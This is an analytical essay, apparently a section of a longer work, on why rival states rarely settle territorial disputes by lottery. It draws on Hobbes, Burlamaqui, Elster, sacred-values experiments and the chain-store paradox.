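When both countries know each other's strength, the losses have to be large to cause a war. In the example with the three factions, the winners could afford to pay off the arms makers as long as at least 13 percent of the money reached them. But if A is unsure about B's costs, even small losses can matter in Davis's model, because they can lead A's government to demand more, which raises the risk that B refuses.

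Cheap transfers can also favour war. A government that can easily tax those who profit from a war can compensate those who suffer from it and so win their support. Davis interprets the steep taxes on high incomes and war profits during the First World War as a bargain of this kind.

Davis also applies the model to the American Revolution. Britain's Navigation Acts cost the colonies only about 0.6 percent of their income, while the war may have caused the largest slump in American history. But merchants and tobacco planters bore much of the cost of British policy, and their influence was far out of proportion to their numbers. The colonies had hardly any taxes or spending programmes through which to compensate them. This fits the model, but he calls his historical examples "far from dispositive", and they do not show that the merchants would have accepted compensation.

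### Constitutions that protect territory

Some constitutions add obstacles that apply only to transfers of territory. France's constitution makes a cession of territory invalid without the consent of the population concerned. Ukraine's constitution of 1996 requires a national referendum on any change to the country's territory. Russia's constitution, as amended in 2020, forbids actions aimed at giving up any part of the country's territory, except for fixing borders with neighbouring states.

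Under a rule like France's, the people of the disputed province would have to vote before the lottery on whether to let chance decide which country they live in. They might agree to avoid a war in their streets, but would otherwise have little reason to. A national referendum could also be held before the draw, though a court might have to decide whether voters can consent to a loss that may never happen. A complete ban on ceding territory would require the government to amend the constitution first, and in an even draw there would be a 50 percent chance that the government won and the amendment proved unnecessary.

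Constitutional limits on ceding territory also apply to negotiated cessions, so they do not explain why governments prefer negotiation to drawing lots. A lottery does differ from a war in this respect, because a government needs approval to hand over a province it lost in a draw, while an enemy army can take the province without that approval.

### Parties and rebel movements

Party leaders can have the same trouble getting their followers to agree. Suppose two parties in a coalition draw lots for the post of prime minister, and parliament then has to vote on the new government. The losing party's members already know the result of the draw when they vote, and they may vote against the government whatever their leader promised. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders before revising its terms for a loan. According to Putnam, the Communists supported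 the new terms at first, but their support collapsed because of a conflict between the party's moderates and hardliners.

Rebel movements may find it even harder to approve a draw in advance. A commander can promise to respect the result, but he decides only later whether his men will put down their weapons. Suppose a movement has three commanders, each with a 75 percent chance of accepting a loss. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three accept is only about 42 percent. In the earlier calculation, B needed at least a 43 percent chance that A would accept a loss, so a government in B's position would refuse the draw, though by a narrow margin.

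That comparison assumes that one commander could restart the war with the same chance of winning as the whole movement. A breakaway group would normally be weaker, so the government might still prefer the draw. But the government would have given up its claim to the prize and still have some fighting to do.

### Why legislatures accept arbitration in advance

Legislatures sometimes agree to be bound by a decision before they know who will win. The U.S. Senate approved the Jay Treaty in 1795 by 20 votes to 10, exactly the two-thirds majority it needed. Nobody could be sure then which river the commissioners would identify as the St. Croix, or how much they would award to British creditors. The treaty also used lots to choose commissioners, so the senators accepted that chance might influence the results.

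Arbitration is still easier to approve than a lottery for the prize itself. If both legislatures think they have a 70 percent chance of winning in arbitration, no lottery can offer both of them odds that good, because their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent.

A court or commission can also help a government avoid the legal difficulty of giving up land. The St. Croix commissioners only had to identify a river, so the losing government could say that it had never owned the land. A lottery for a province that both states claim does not show who owned it before, so the loser looks much more as if it is giving territory away. Two governments could try to avoid this by using a lottery to fix an unclear border. An exception like Russia's might cover a lottery for a few kilometres of unmarked frontier, but it would hardly cover one for a province.

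## Giving the public a reason for the outcome

Suppose both legislatures approve a draw with even odds for a province, and state A loses. A's government then has to tell its people, including those who live in the province, why it is handing the province over. It can say only that the other side won the draw. Many people think a government owes its citizens a better reason than that, and they might object even if the draw was fair.

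The objection contains three complaints: a lottery ignores who has the better claim, it gives the losers nothing they can accept, and it shows contempt for the thing at stake. Each needs its own answer. If two claims are equally strong, for example, the first complaint fails, but the lottery still gives the losers nothing they can accept.

### What the jurists allowed

Legal and political writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries included lots among the peaceful ways to settle a dispute. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes says that people should share a thing they cannot divide. If they cannot share it, they should draw lots for it, or take turns and draw lots for the first turn. He argues that equity requires an equal distribution, and he can imagine no other way to achieve one in such cases. On this view, the reason for using a lottery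 is that the two sides have equal rights.

Hobbes was writing about individuals who make peace with one another, so applying his rule to states extends it. The rule would also disappoint many claimants, because Hobbes counts being born first and taking possession first as "natural" lots, alongside the lots that competitors agree to draw. He concludes that a thing nobody can divide or share should go to the first possessor, or in some cases to the firstborn. A state that occupied an island first could therefore reply that it had already won the lot.

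In *Of those things, which ought to precede war*, the Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui lists three ways for states to settle a difference without fighting: talks, arbitration and casting lots. He allows lots only when the dispute is about something the sovereign fully owns and could give up at will. Otherwise, he argues, the sovereign must defend his subjects' lives, honour and religion, and the dignity of the state, so he may not give up his best means of defence and "refer his case to chance".

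Burlamaqui's argument is about what a ruler owes to others, so it can hold even though a war at even odds also leaves the case to chance, and kills people as well. A trustee who loses his client's money in a sensible investment has done his job, while one who loses it at roulette has not, even if the odds were the same. Likewise, a ruler who fights and loses has at least tried to defend his people. The attempt may not be worth an expected loss of 20 to each side, particularly to the people who would die in it.

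Burlamaqui makes an exception only for a ruler who has been unjustly attacked and is too weak to resist effectively. Such a ruler may draw lots, because an uncertain danger is better than a certain one. This permits lotteries where the stronger side has least reason to agree. If A were certain to win a war over a prize worth 100 and would lose only 2 by fighting, A would expect 98 from the war and would refuse any draw that gave B more than a 2 percent chance. Burlamaqui's rule still forbids a draw between equals, where it would save the most.

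He objects less to combat between champions. He sees no reason why two nations should not prevent a war by letting a few chosen men fight it out, as the Horatii and Curiatii did in Roman legend. He worries about risking a whole state on one fight, since a country that loses a battle or two can recover, but he would accept this as the lesser evil when a war had no prospect of a good end. He dismisses as superstition the belief that God gives victory to the just side in such fights. So he does not think a duel reveals who is right any more than a lot does, yet he places fewer limits on it, perhaps because the champions at least do something for their country.

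### When reasons run out

People resist lotteries even when they cannot find a good reason to prefer either side. In *Taming Chance*, a pair of lectures, Elster (1987) asks why societies use lotteries so rarely when there are good arguments for them. He thinks a lottery is reasonable when the options are equally good, when the difference between them is too small to be worth finding, or when there is no agreed way to compare them.

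Many territorial disputes fit the last description. State A may claim a province because it ruled there for three centuries, and state B because most of the inhabitants speak its language. No scale converts years of rule into numbers of speakers. Elster mentions a case where people did agree on a scale. At the end of the Second World War, the U.S. Army used a points system based on an opinion survey to decide which soldiers could go home first. He argues that it worked because nearly everyone agreed that a soldier's contribution to the war mattered most. Rival states have no such agreement, and Elster suggests that people who can't reach one might as well use a lottery.

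He gives several reasons why they do not. People want reasons to decide the outcome directly, but an argument for holding a lottery supports only the choice of method, and chance still decides who wins. People also dislike close decisions, and often change the weight they give to each consideration until one option looks clearly better. A lottery prevents this, because anyone who proposes one admits that the decision is close. And if it is close, the loser may later regret not having looked for more evidence.

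The psychologist Amos Tversky told Elster about an unpublished study in which he described two apartments to subjects, who could take one or keep looking and risk losing both. For some subjects, one apartment was cheaper and the other closer to campus, and both were quite good. For others, one apartment was better in both respects, but neither was very good. More people kept looking in the first case, although the apartments were better. Two governments with good but different claims may likewise appoint another commission of historians instead of tossing a coin.

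Searching for a reason can do more harm than good. Elster calls the habit an "addiction to reason" and gives the example of parents fighting over custody of a child. If both parents are fit, a court can rarely predict which of them would raise the child better. The lawsuit also makes the parents more hostile to each other, which hurts the child more than a wrong choice would. Elster therefore argues for deciding such cases by lot. War is a close parallel, since the fight in the running example destroys 40 of a prize worth 100. But a judge can impose a lottery on parents who each feel sure of being the better one, while nobody can impose one on A and B. Both governments would therefore have to admit that their claim was not clearly superior, or at least act as if they had.

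### A lottery takes no account of the merits

Courts show how strongly people want decisions to be based on the merits. According to Elster, an English decision of 1665 allowed deadlocked jurors to cast lots instead of having a retrial. Another decision reversed it eleven years later, and by the eighteenth century a jury that cast lots was committing a serious misdemeanour. More recently, Louisiana's judiciary commission recommended disciplining a Baton Rouge city judge for appearing to decide cases by tossing coins.

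Elster explains this by the law's refusal to admit that a case has no right answer. Judges may find a case close but must still decide it. The legal scholar John Coons, whom Elster discusses, defends this refusal on practical grounds. If courts could split the difference in doubtful cases, people would bring more cases, and judges who wanted to avoid a painful decision would find more of them doubtful. The same could happen between states. A government with a weak claim to a neighbour's island has little reason to raise it if a court would reject it, but if a lottery gave the government a 20 percent chance of winning an island worth 100, the claim would be worth 20.

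The usual defense of using a lottery to settle a dispute between armed states is that war ignores the merits too. An army can win for a bad cause as easily as for a good one, so a lottery with the same odds is no less just and kills fewer people. This answers someone who would otherwise choose war, but not someone who thinks a court should decide, or citizens who see defeat in war as an injustice but at least one they never agreed to.

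The philosopher John Broome suggested to Elster that when people have unequal claims to something indivisible, each should get a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. If B's claim to the province were stronger by 70 to 30, Broome's draw would give it to A three times in ten. This would seem to meet the complaint, but Elster tentatively disagrees. Once people have settled on a standard, he finds it perverse to adopt a method that will sometimes favour the weaker claim, and he expects the stronger claimant who loses to find the result monstrously unjust.

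States face a further difficulty, because the odds that would prevent a war depend on military strength. Suppose A would win a war 80 percent of the time, while neutral lawyers give B a 70 percent chance of winning in court. With the usual war costs of 20, A will refuse any draw that gives it less than a 60 percent chance, so B can have at most 40 percent, however good its claim. B's government would have to tell its people that the odds were against them because the other side had the bigger army. A draw could both prevent the war and look fair only if each side's military strength roughly matched the strength of its claim.

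#### Keeping bad reasons out

One defence of lotteries is that they exclude bad reasons for a decision along with good ones. Elster notes that officials who select people by lot cannot favour their friends, punish their enemies or sell their decisions, and that the people they select from have nobody to bribe. He thinks this is probably why it made sense for Florence to draw political officials by lot, given how little the city's factions trusted each other. Two states that suspect every possible arbitrator of bias are in a similar position.

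However, a lottery keeps bad reasons out only after the parties have agreed to hold it. If B has a much stronger claim, a mediator who proposes an even draw may be doing A a favour. A great power could also ask for a lottery whenever it expected to lose in court, and for a court hearing whenever it expected to win. The public would then have good reason to be suspicious, even though the draw itself was honest.

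### What the loser can be told

Some philosophers reply that a lottery does give the losers a reason to accept the result, because it was fair and they could easily have won. "Easily" here means that, whatever the odds, a tiny change, such as a slightly harder flick of the coin, would have been enough to reverse the result. Even a side with one slip in five could say this, because the official might have drawn the next slip instead.

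On this view, one lottery can give the loser a stronger reason than another with the same odds. Suppose A and B agree that the province will go to A if an old treaty, which neither has read, has an odd number of words. As far as anyone knows, the odds are even, but the number of words was fixed long ago, so the losing side never had any real prospect of winning. If they instead toss a coin in front of both delegations, either side could still win until the coin lands.

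A past event may be more secure, however, because, as Elster points out, the parties cannot manipulate the result. He retells a story in which Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place on a certain day. Darius had his horse meet a mare there beforehand, and won. To stop one side from exploiting private knowledge of an event, Elster would let one side choose the event and the other decide which result favors whom. For example, B could propose the number of words in the treaty, and A could then choose odd or even.

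Honest organisers can also run a flawed draw. In the American draft lottery of 1940, officials drew from 9,000 numbers to decide which men would be called up first, and no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. This would practically never happen with properly mixed numbers. Poor mixing also spoiled the draft lottery of 1970. The losers of a draw for a province would have a strong motive to search for such a flaw, and if they found one, the reason their government had given them for the outcome would be worthless.

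#### Whether a nation could easily have won

Even when the draw is flawless, telling the loser "you could easily have won" seems to suit two patients who need the same kidney better than it suits a nation. The patient who loses is the same person who could have won, and he is the only one who needs the explanation. A nation that loses a province has to explain the loss again to each generation. People born there thirty years later did not take part in the draw, and if it had gone the other way, their parents might never have met and they might never have been born, so it makes little sense to tell them that they could easily have won.

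The people who live in the province on the day of the draw are in an odd position too, because their government is a party to the lottery but they are closer to being the prize. Some may be glad to change countries. Others might accept that A could have won and still ask why either state was entitled to gamble for them. If they had voted for the draw, their own consent seems a better reason to give them than how close they came to winning. Those who voted against it could be given only the majority's consent as a reason.

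The winner also has to justify the outcome to the people of the province. B must collect taxes and enforce laws there, and people are more likely to obey a government they think has a right to rule them. A conqueror can give them no better reason than the winner of a draw can, but it usually has an army in place. One supposed attraction of a draw is that nobody needs to send an army.

Knowing they nearly won also might not make people more willing to accept a loss. A country that narrowly lost a war might treat how close it came to winning as a reason to try again. The reply is meant to show that the losers were treated with respect, which may be true whether or not it consoles them.

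#### How losers react

The evidence Elster reviews only partly supports the defenders of lotteries. He cites research in which a bad result left people dissatisfied even though the procedure was fair, contrary to the common assumption that a fair defeat is easier to bear than an unfair one. People who lose to a biased judge can blame the judge and keep their self-respect. In a study of the American draft lottery, young men with unlucky numbers tended to think less of themselves afterwards, although chance should also protect self-respect, since losing a lottery does not reflect on the loser's merit. Elster links this to a tendency to believe that the world is just, which leads people who suffer by chance to look for reasons they deserved it. He adds that other findings are mixed.

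Before the Civil War, English communities tried to agree on their members of Parliament without a contest, because rejection by the voters was a public dishonour. When too many candidates came forward, the local gentry sometimes persuaded them to draw lots. In one case, two candidates disputed only who should have the first place, and the justices recommended a draw so that fortune could decide "without touch to either of your credit".

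But drawing lots did not always protect a candidate's honour. One candidate refused to draw lots because it might look as though the freeholders had declined to elect him because of rumours about him. Elster concludes that lots could save everyone's honour unless the candidates had exchanged too many insults, after which only victory would satisfy them. States close to war have usually exchanged too many insults for a draw to save their honour.

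Religious belief once gave people a reason for a lottery's outcome. Elster finds that lotteries are more common where people can see the result as God's will. Under old Frisian law, when an unknown person had killed a man, the accusers named seven suspects, and a draw with even odds decided whether one of them was guilty. If so, a second draw picked the culprit. Elster thinks the Frisians very probably saw this as divine proof. To someone who believes that, the draw picks the loser because he is guilty, which is an excellent reason for the result. A modern government that decides by lottery cannot give its people such a reason.

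### Contempt for the prize

The complaint about contempt is that a coin toss can suggest indifference to the people it affects. According to Cognition and Culture's *Why do we flip coins?*, criminals and sociopaths in popular culture toss coins to show that they don't care what happens to their victims. Its example is the killer in the film *No Country for Old Men*, who makes a victim call a coin toss. If a government tossed a coin for a province, the people there might think it did not much mind losing them.

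Elster's proposal for custody cases met the same complaint. One legal scholar reported that some people found it callous and an evasion of responsibility to children and to justice. Elster answers that the lottery is meant to protect the child from the harm of a long lawsuit. A government could similarly say that it agreed to a lottery because it cared too much about the province to fight a war in it. But people understand the image of a coin toss immediately, and this argument takes a paragraph to explain.

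Contempt can itself lead to violence. Hobbes made it a law of nature that nobody should show hatred or contempt for another, because most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. Ceremony might help a little, since a draw with sealed urns, foreign judges and both heads of state present would look more serious than a coin toss, though the odds would be the same. But anything that makes the draw look more serious also makes it more public, and so harder for the loser to play down. Perhaps no ceremony would be enough for people who hold the land sacred.

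### Whether acceptance falls as the stakes rise

*Decisions by coin toss: Inappropriate but fair* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) tested these attitudes in a series of experiments. People were given dilemmas with no decisive argument for either option. Even those who agreed that there was no such argument strongly opposed tossing a coin. The opposition persisted when the researchers varied the importance of the consequences, the similarity of the options, the kind of random device and several other features. It was especially strong in matters of life and death, even when people agreed that those in danger should have the same chance of being saved.

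Unfairness therefore can't be the only objection. Keren and Teigen suggest that using a random device may seem to conflict with the ideas that decisions should rest on arguments and that decision-makers should take personal responsibility. Both ideas apply strongly to heads of government. But the experiments used imaginary dilemmas in which the respondents had nothing to lose, whereas the citizens of A and B would. A lottery might also look better when the alternative is as bad as war.

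People can also take a coin toss seriously when the decision is their own. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who were undecided about a change in their lives to toss a virtual coin. Those whose toss came up for change were more likely to have made the change months later. According to Cognition and Culture, he also found that people who made a change were happier if the coin had come up for it. But these people had chosen to consult the coin and were free to ignore it, and their decisions did not create a losing side.

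Elster's historical examples show that high stakes alone do not rule out lotteries. In several Swedish and Finnish cases from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a group had killed someone and nobody could tell who had struck the fatal blow. Lots determined which member of the group would be sentenced to death. In the twentieth century, the United States used lotteries to decide the order in which it drafted men who might die in a war, though it would never have settled a territorial dispute that way.

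Elster observes that societies have used lotteries more often to assign burdens than to distribute scarce goods, a pattern the military draft may help explain. Somebody has to serve, one young man is about as suitable as the next, and most would rather not be chosen. A lottery then looks like a way to share the danger equally, and the state that runs it can punish anyone who refuses to go. In a dispute over a province, however, each side thinks the land already belongs to it, so each will see a lottery as a way to take that land away, and equal odds will not seem fair.

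## Dealing with stakes that people hold sacred

Some people would refuse to gamble for a piece of land, however good the reasons for a lottery, because the land is sacred to them. A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for any amount of material goods. It need not be religious. Bolton (2024) argues in *Security, Society, and the Perennial Struggles over the Sacred* that a shared faith in sacred things holds modern nations together too.

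If A's people hold a province sacred, raising the offer for it can make them angrier. This distinguishes a sacred value from a very high price. If they simply wanted 90 for the province, they would refuse B's offer of 60, and B could come back with 95. A higher offer might still not be enough, but it should never make them angrier.

### Offering money for something sacred

Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007) with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise. They made up 46 percent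 of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal, chosen at random. The first contained only a painful compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The table shows four of the six sets of deals.

| Participants | Compromise by their side | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
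|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the refugees' right of return as legitimate, without admitting any | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for ten years from Israel | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
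| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the EU | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

When the deal came with a benefit, participants who were not absolutists opposed it less, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence against it. Offering the loser money or a consolation prize might therefore win over some of the losing side and enrage others.

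The second settler experiment matters most for lotteries because the added benefit was peace, and the absolutists reacted badly to that as well. The main argument for a lottery is that it saves the 40 that a war would destroy, so A's envoy could make a sacred dispute worse just by explaining this advantage.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, roughly halving the odds that an absolutist student would report intense anger and disgust, and also the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. The participants did not think these deals were more likely to succeed, so expectations of a better outcome do not seem to explain the effect. In interviews from 2006, a Hamas spokesman said that Israel should first apologise for 1948, and a retired Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish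 state.

The deals were imaginary, and what people say about violence may differ from what they would do. The evidence that symbolic concessions reduced settlers' support for violence was borderline, even though the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction.

Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), says his team found the same backfire over Islamic law and over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review of research on the will to fight, also warns that buying off committed opponents could backfire. Both rely on work by Atran and his collaborators, so they add less support than an independent replication would. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes two studies that found less activity in certain frontal areas of the brain when people expressed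 willingness to fight and die for sacred values than for other values. But both studies selected people with extreme views, so the findings may not apply to most citizens.

Ordinary citizens may have more room to compromise. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to compare 256 possible deals, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, prisoner releases and access to holy sites for everyone. A deal can be popular overall while a committed minority finds it intolerable, so these results are compatible with the backfire. But they suggest that sacred values rule out fewer agreements than the absolutists' answers alone imply.

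### Taboo and tragic choices

Whether a lottery would provoke the same anger as a sale depends on what people object to in a sale. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) argues that people object to the comparison itself. On this view, a parent who seriously works out how much money a child is worth has already failed as a parent, even if they decide no sum would be enough. The paper calls exchanging something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred things a tragic trade-off.

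In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at the taboo version averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money for other hospital needs and 2.45 when he paid for Johnny's transplant. In the tragic version, it averaged about 3.8 whichever boy he saved.

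People also judged Robert by how long he took to decide. Outrage was only 1.51 when he chose Johnny over the money at once, but 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. In the tragic version, people judged him more kindly when he thought for a long time. A government that spends months negotiating over a holy city could therefore look wise or corrupt, depending on what people think it is weighing against the city.

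In an earlier experiment, proposals to sell votes or body organs outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept the violation of a sacred value once somebody describes it as a routine or tragic choice. A leader might defend an agreement by saying that she is weighing the holy city against the lives of her soldiers, which are sacred too. But her opponents can call it gambling with the city, and the settlers' reaction to an offer of peace suggests that the tragic description will not persuade everyone.

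### Where indivisibility comes from

A lottery is useful only if the sides cannot share the prize, and scholars disagree about whether sacredness prevents sharing. The political scientist Ron Hassner argues that holy places are hard to divide because of what believers think they are. He compares the problem to the judgment of Solomon, in which two women claim one baby and half a baby is no use to either. According to Naama's review of *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner argues that believers regard any attempt to divide a shrine or change its status as sacrilege. His examples of failed solutions include physical barriers, excluding one group, and alternation, in which each group has its own times.

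The updated edition of Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* (2025) re-evaluates his findings and surveys current conflicts over holy sites. Its summary still includes the claims that holy places cannot be shared or divided as other territory can, and that purely political means cannot resolve disputes over them.

Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, thinks politicians create indivisibility, usually without meaning to. In her account, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), politicians justify a claim in whatever way will win support at home or put pressure on the other side. Some justifications appeal to one audience but make it impossible to recognise the rival's claim as legitimate. A leader who tells voters that God or history gave them the whole city cannot easily tell them later that the other side has a case. Goddard traces this process in Ulster and Jerusalem,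 and argues that indivisibility was not inevitable in either place.

Goddard's account does not necessarily make such disputes easier to settle. Toft, who explains ethnic violence by indivisible territory, points out that once people have made something indivisible, it behaves much as if it were naturally so, unless they can easily reverse this. But Goddard's account does suggest proposing a lottery early, while a politician could still describe her side's claim as a strong one among others. A lottery would be compatible with that description, but not with ten years of speeches about a sacred and exclusive right.

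The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, accepts that shrines and sacred objects are mostly indivisible but argues that whole countries and cities are not. A shrine has walls, rules about who may enter and rituals to keep it pure, whereas sacred land has vague borders and stays holy even when people drop litter on it. Sosis thinks that believers distinguish the physical territory from an ideal that nobody can divide. Jews, for example, say "Next year in Jerusalem" rather than "Next year in West Jerusalem", although few of them now go to the eastern half.

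His fieldwork in Israel shows how flexible the borders can be. Several people told him that the holy men buried at Meron protected the town from terrorism. After a suicide bomber killed nine bus passengers at the Meron junction in 2002, they said that the junction was outside the town's historical borders. Policy can be flexible too. From 1972, Israeli governments proclaimed that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, but in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there.

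Sosis relies mainly on one religion and one country, and he says that other cases still need study. The withdrawal from Gaza also doesn't show that the settlers themselves had stopped thinking of the land as sacred. Still, his distinction between land and shrines suggests that a sacred province may not need a lottery, because the two sides could divide the ground while each keeps its ideal of the whole. A lottery would be most useful for a single shrine, which can't be divided acceptably, but that is also where the rules about how to treat the place are strictest.

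### Risking a sacred thing on a draw

Selling a holy city means naming a sum of money that is worth as much as the city. A draw might seem to avoid this, but whether it does depends on the odds. Let V be the value of the city to A, on the scale where a war costs each side 20. With even odds in a war, A should prefer an even draw whenever

0.5V > 0.5V − 20,

which is true however large V is. So A can accept the draw without putting any limit on what the city is worth. But suppose A accepts a draw that gives it only a 45 percent chance. This makes sense only if

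0.45V > 0.5V − 20,

which means that V is less than 400. A has given up five percentage points of its chance of keeping the city to avoid a war that would cost it 20, and its critics can work out the price.

When A and B are equally likely to win a war over A's city, both sides would normally accept any draw that gave A between a 30 and a 70 percent chance of keeping it. But if A's people put the chance of keeping the city above everything else, and count lives and money only when that chance is equal, they will refuse anything below 50 percent, if they consider a draw at all. If B's people feel the same way, only a draw at exactly 50 percent is left. The two sides then have to agree precisely on each side's chance of winning a war. If A put its own chance at 51 percent and B put its own at 50, no draw would satisfy both.

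This helps explain why negotiations over a lottery would fail, but not why people would refuse one at the right odds. Someone who thinks the city is infinitely valuable should still prefer a lottery to a war that gives the same chance of keeping it and kills thousands of people.

The refusal makes more sense if a sacred value is a rule about what people may do, as Ginges and colleagues suggest, and not just an important goal. The absolutist settlers believed that Jews must never give up any of the land, whatever they gained by it. A country that fights for a holy city and loses has not agreed to give it up, but one that signs an agreement to hand over the city if a ball is red has done so, even if the ball turns out to be white. Fighting can even be the duty itself, and then no lottery could fulfil it, whatever the odds. *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, then the leader of Palestinian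 Islamic Jihad, who refused in 2009 to discuss a political solution and told his interviewers: "Our sacred duty is to fight, to resist occupation of our sacred land".

Neither the deals that Ginges and colleagues described nor Robert's choices at the hospital included a draw, so applying those results to lotteries is guesswork. Keren and Teigen's coin-toss experiments are more relevant, because people opposed the coin especially strongly when human lives, which most people hold sacred, were at risk. Nobody in those dilemmas was buying a life, so a method can offend without setting a price. But the experiments did not compare the coin with a sale. A draw with the same odds as the war probably offends less than a sale does, though absolutists may still find it unacceptable.

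A side that agrees to an even draw treats the other's claim as equal to its own. The results on symbolic concessions suggest that a draw might cause less offence if both governments said this openly, because each would be making the kind of concession that reduced anger among absolutists on the other side. But each would also be asking its own absolutists to accept such a concession. In one experiment, the compromise that the students had to judge was a concession of this kind, recognising the Jewish people's historic right to Israel.

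### When people believed that God decided the lot

People who hold things sacred have not always objected to lots. The Frisians in Elster's example, who drew lots to identify a killer, probably saw the result as God's will, which is evidence that randomness is not offensive in itself. Religious Jews in Israel often told Sosis that they had no right to give the land back, because it was God's and he had given it to them. Someone with that belief could in principle accept a lot that expressed God's decision about who should have the land, but would see a lot decided only by chance as the two governments gambling with something that belongs to God.

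Chance can also threaten the story that makes a place sacred. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject suggestions that ordinary causes could have changed events in the Bible, such as the suggestion that if Joseph had left Mary, Jesus would have grown up with one parent and had a different personality. To a believer, these events had to happen as they did. People who lose a fair lottery can usually console themselves that they could easily have won, but if the prize was a holy city, that thought would be close to heresy. It would trouble the winners too, because they would have to believe both that the city was theirs by divine right and that they had won it by chance.

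Drawing lots can reveal God's will only to people who believe that it does. The Frisians shared a religion and a legal system, but two states that dispute a shrine often share neither. The winners might attribute the result to God while the losers attribute it to the official who drew the ball. Each side's clergy would have to declare in advance that the draw was binding. Clergy have sometimes made surprising exceptions to religious law for their own governments. When rebels seized the Great Mosque of Mecca in 1979, Saudi clerics found a legal basis for using firearms in a sanctuary where Islamic law forbids fighting. Naama, in a review, attributes this to the clerics' close relations with the ruling dynasty, but the clergy of two rival faiths have no such relationship with each other.

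Hassner advises political leaders to consult religious experts, because solutions reached without clerics have failed. But in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, Dumper describes a cleric from one of the religious bodies responsible for sites in Jerusalem's Old City who disagreed. He had despaired of reaching an agreement with his counterparts, and concluded that involving clerics was an obstacle.

The decline of belief in divine lots therefore only partly explains modern refusals. The Frisian draw picked a culprit from within one community and did not transfer anything sacred to a rival. Even people who believed that God controlled the lot might have refused to let it give their holiest shrine to another religion. Nationalists who hold land sacred for the nation's own sake have a further reason to refuse, because they may not believe in any god who could award it to someone else.

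## Protecting a reputation for resolve against future challengers

So far A has had only one rival. Many governments have several, and the others can watch how the government responds to the first one's claim. A government willing to risk one province in a draw might still refuse the draw because it expects four more claimants to ask for the same terms.

Resolve is a side's willingness to endure the losses of fighting rather than give way. A reputation for resolve is what others believe about that willingness, and they judge it mainly by the side's past actions, since threats are easy to make. This reputation differs from audience costs because the people who react are future challengers rather than voters at home.

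### Five regions and five claimants

Suppose a state holds five regions worth 10 each. Each region has a different possible claimant, which would have a 0.3 probability of winning a war for it. A war would do 6 in damage to the state. One claimant would suffer 2 in damage, so it expects to gain 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 from a war, and its threat to fight is real. The other four would each suffer 4, so they expect 3 − 4 = −1 and are bluffing. The state cannot tell which claimant is serious.

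If the state grants a draw with a 30 percent chance of winning to anyone who asks, every claimant gains 3 on average by asking, so all five ask. The state loses 5 × 3 = 15 on average. If it instead fights every claimant, and they know it will, the bluffers stay away. The state then faces only the serious claimant and loses 3 + 6 = 9.

Fighting is the better policy for the state, even though both it and the serious claimant would prefer a draw to their war. A draw with that claimant leaves the state 6 better off, but the state loses 3 on each bluffer who asks for one. The draw policy is therefore better only if there are fewer than two bluffers. Powell's equivalent costless lottery replaces a war that would otherwise happen, but a state that offers it to everyone also holds draws with four bluffers who would not have fought.

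The state could offer worse odds. The serious claimant expects to gain only 1 from a war, so it should accept any chance above 10 percent. If the state offered all five claimants an 11 percent chance, it would expect to lose 5.5, and it would lose less by fighting only if there were eight or more bluffers. But the state would have to know what losses the serious claimant would suffer in a war, and if it offered too little, the claimant would still fight.

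### The chain-store paradox

A policy of fighting deters bluffers only if they believe the state will follow it. Suppose the serious claimant calls up its troops, convincing the state that the claimant will fight. If only that region mattered, the state should agree to the lottery and lose 3, instead of fighting and losing 9. It has a reason to fight only if doing so will deter the other claimants.

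Economists first studied this problem with shops. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with branches in 20 towns that faces one possible competitor in each, one town after another. A price war hurts both firms, but a few early ones might scare off later competitors. With full information, this does not work. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market, and the competitor, knowing this, will enter. A price war in the 19th town therefore cannot deter the last competitor, so the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called the result a paradox because a sensible chain would seem to behave differently.

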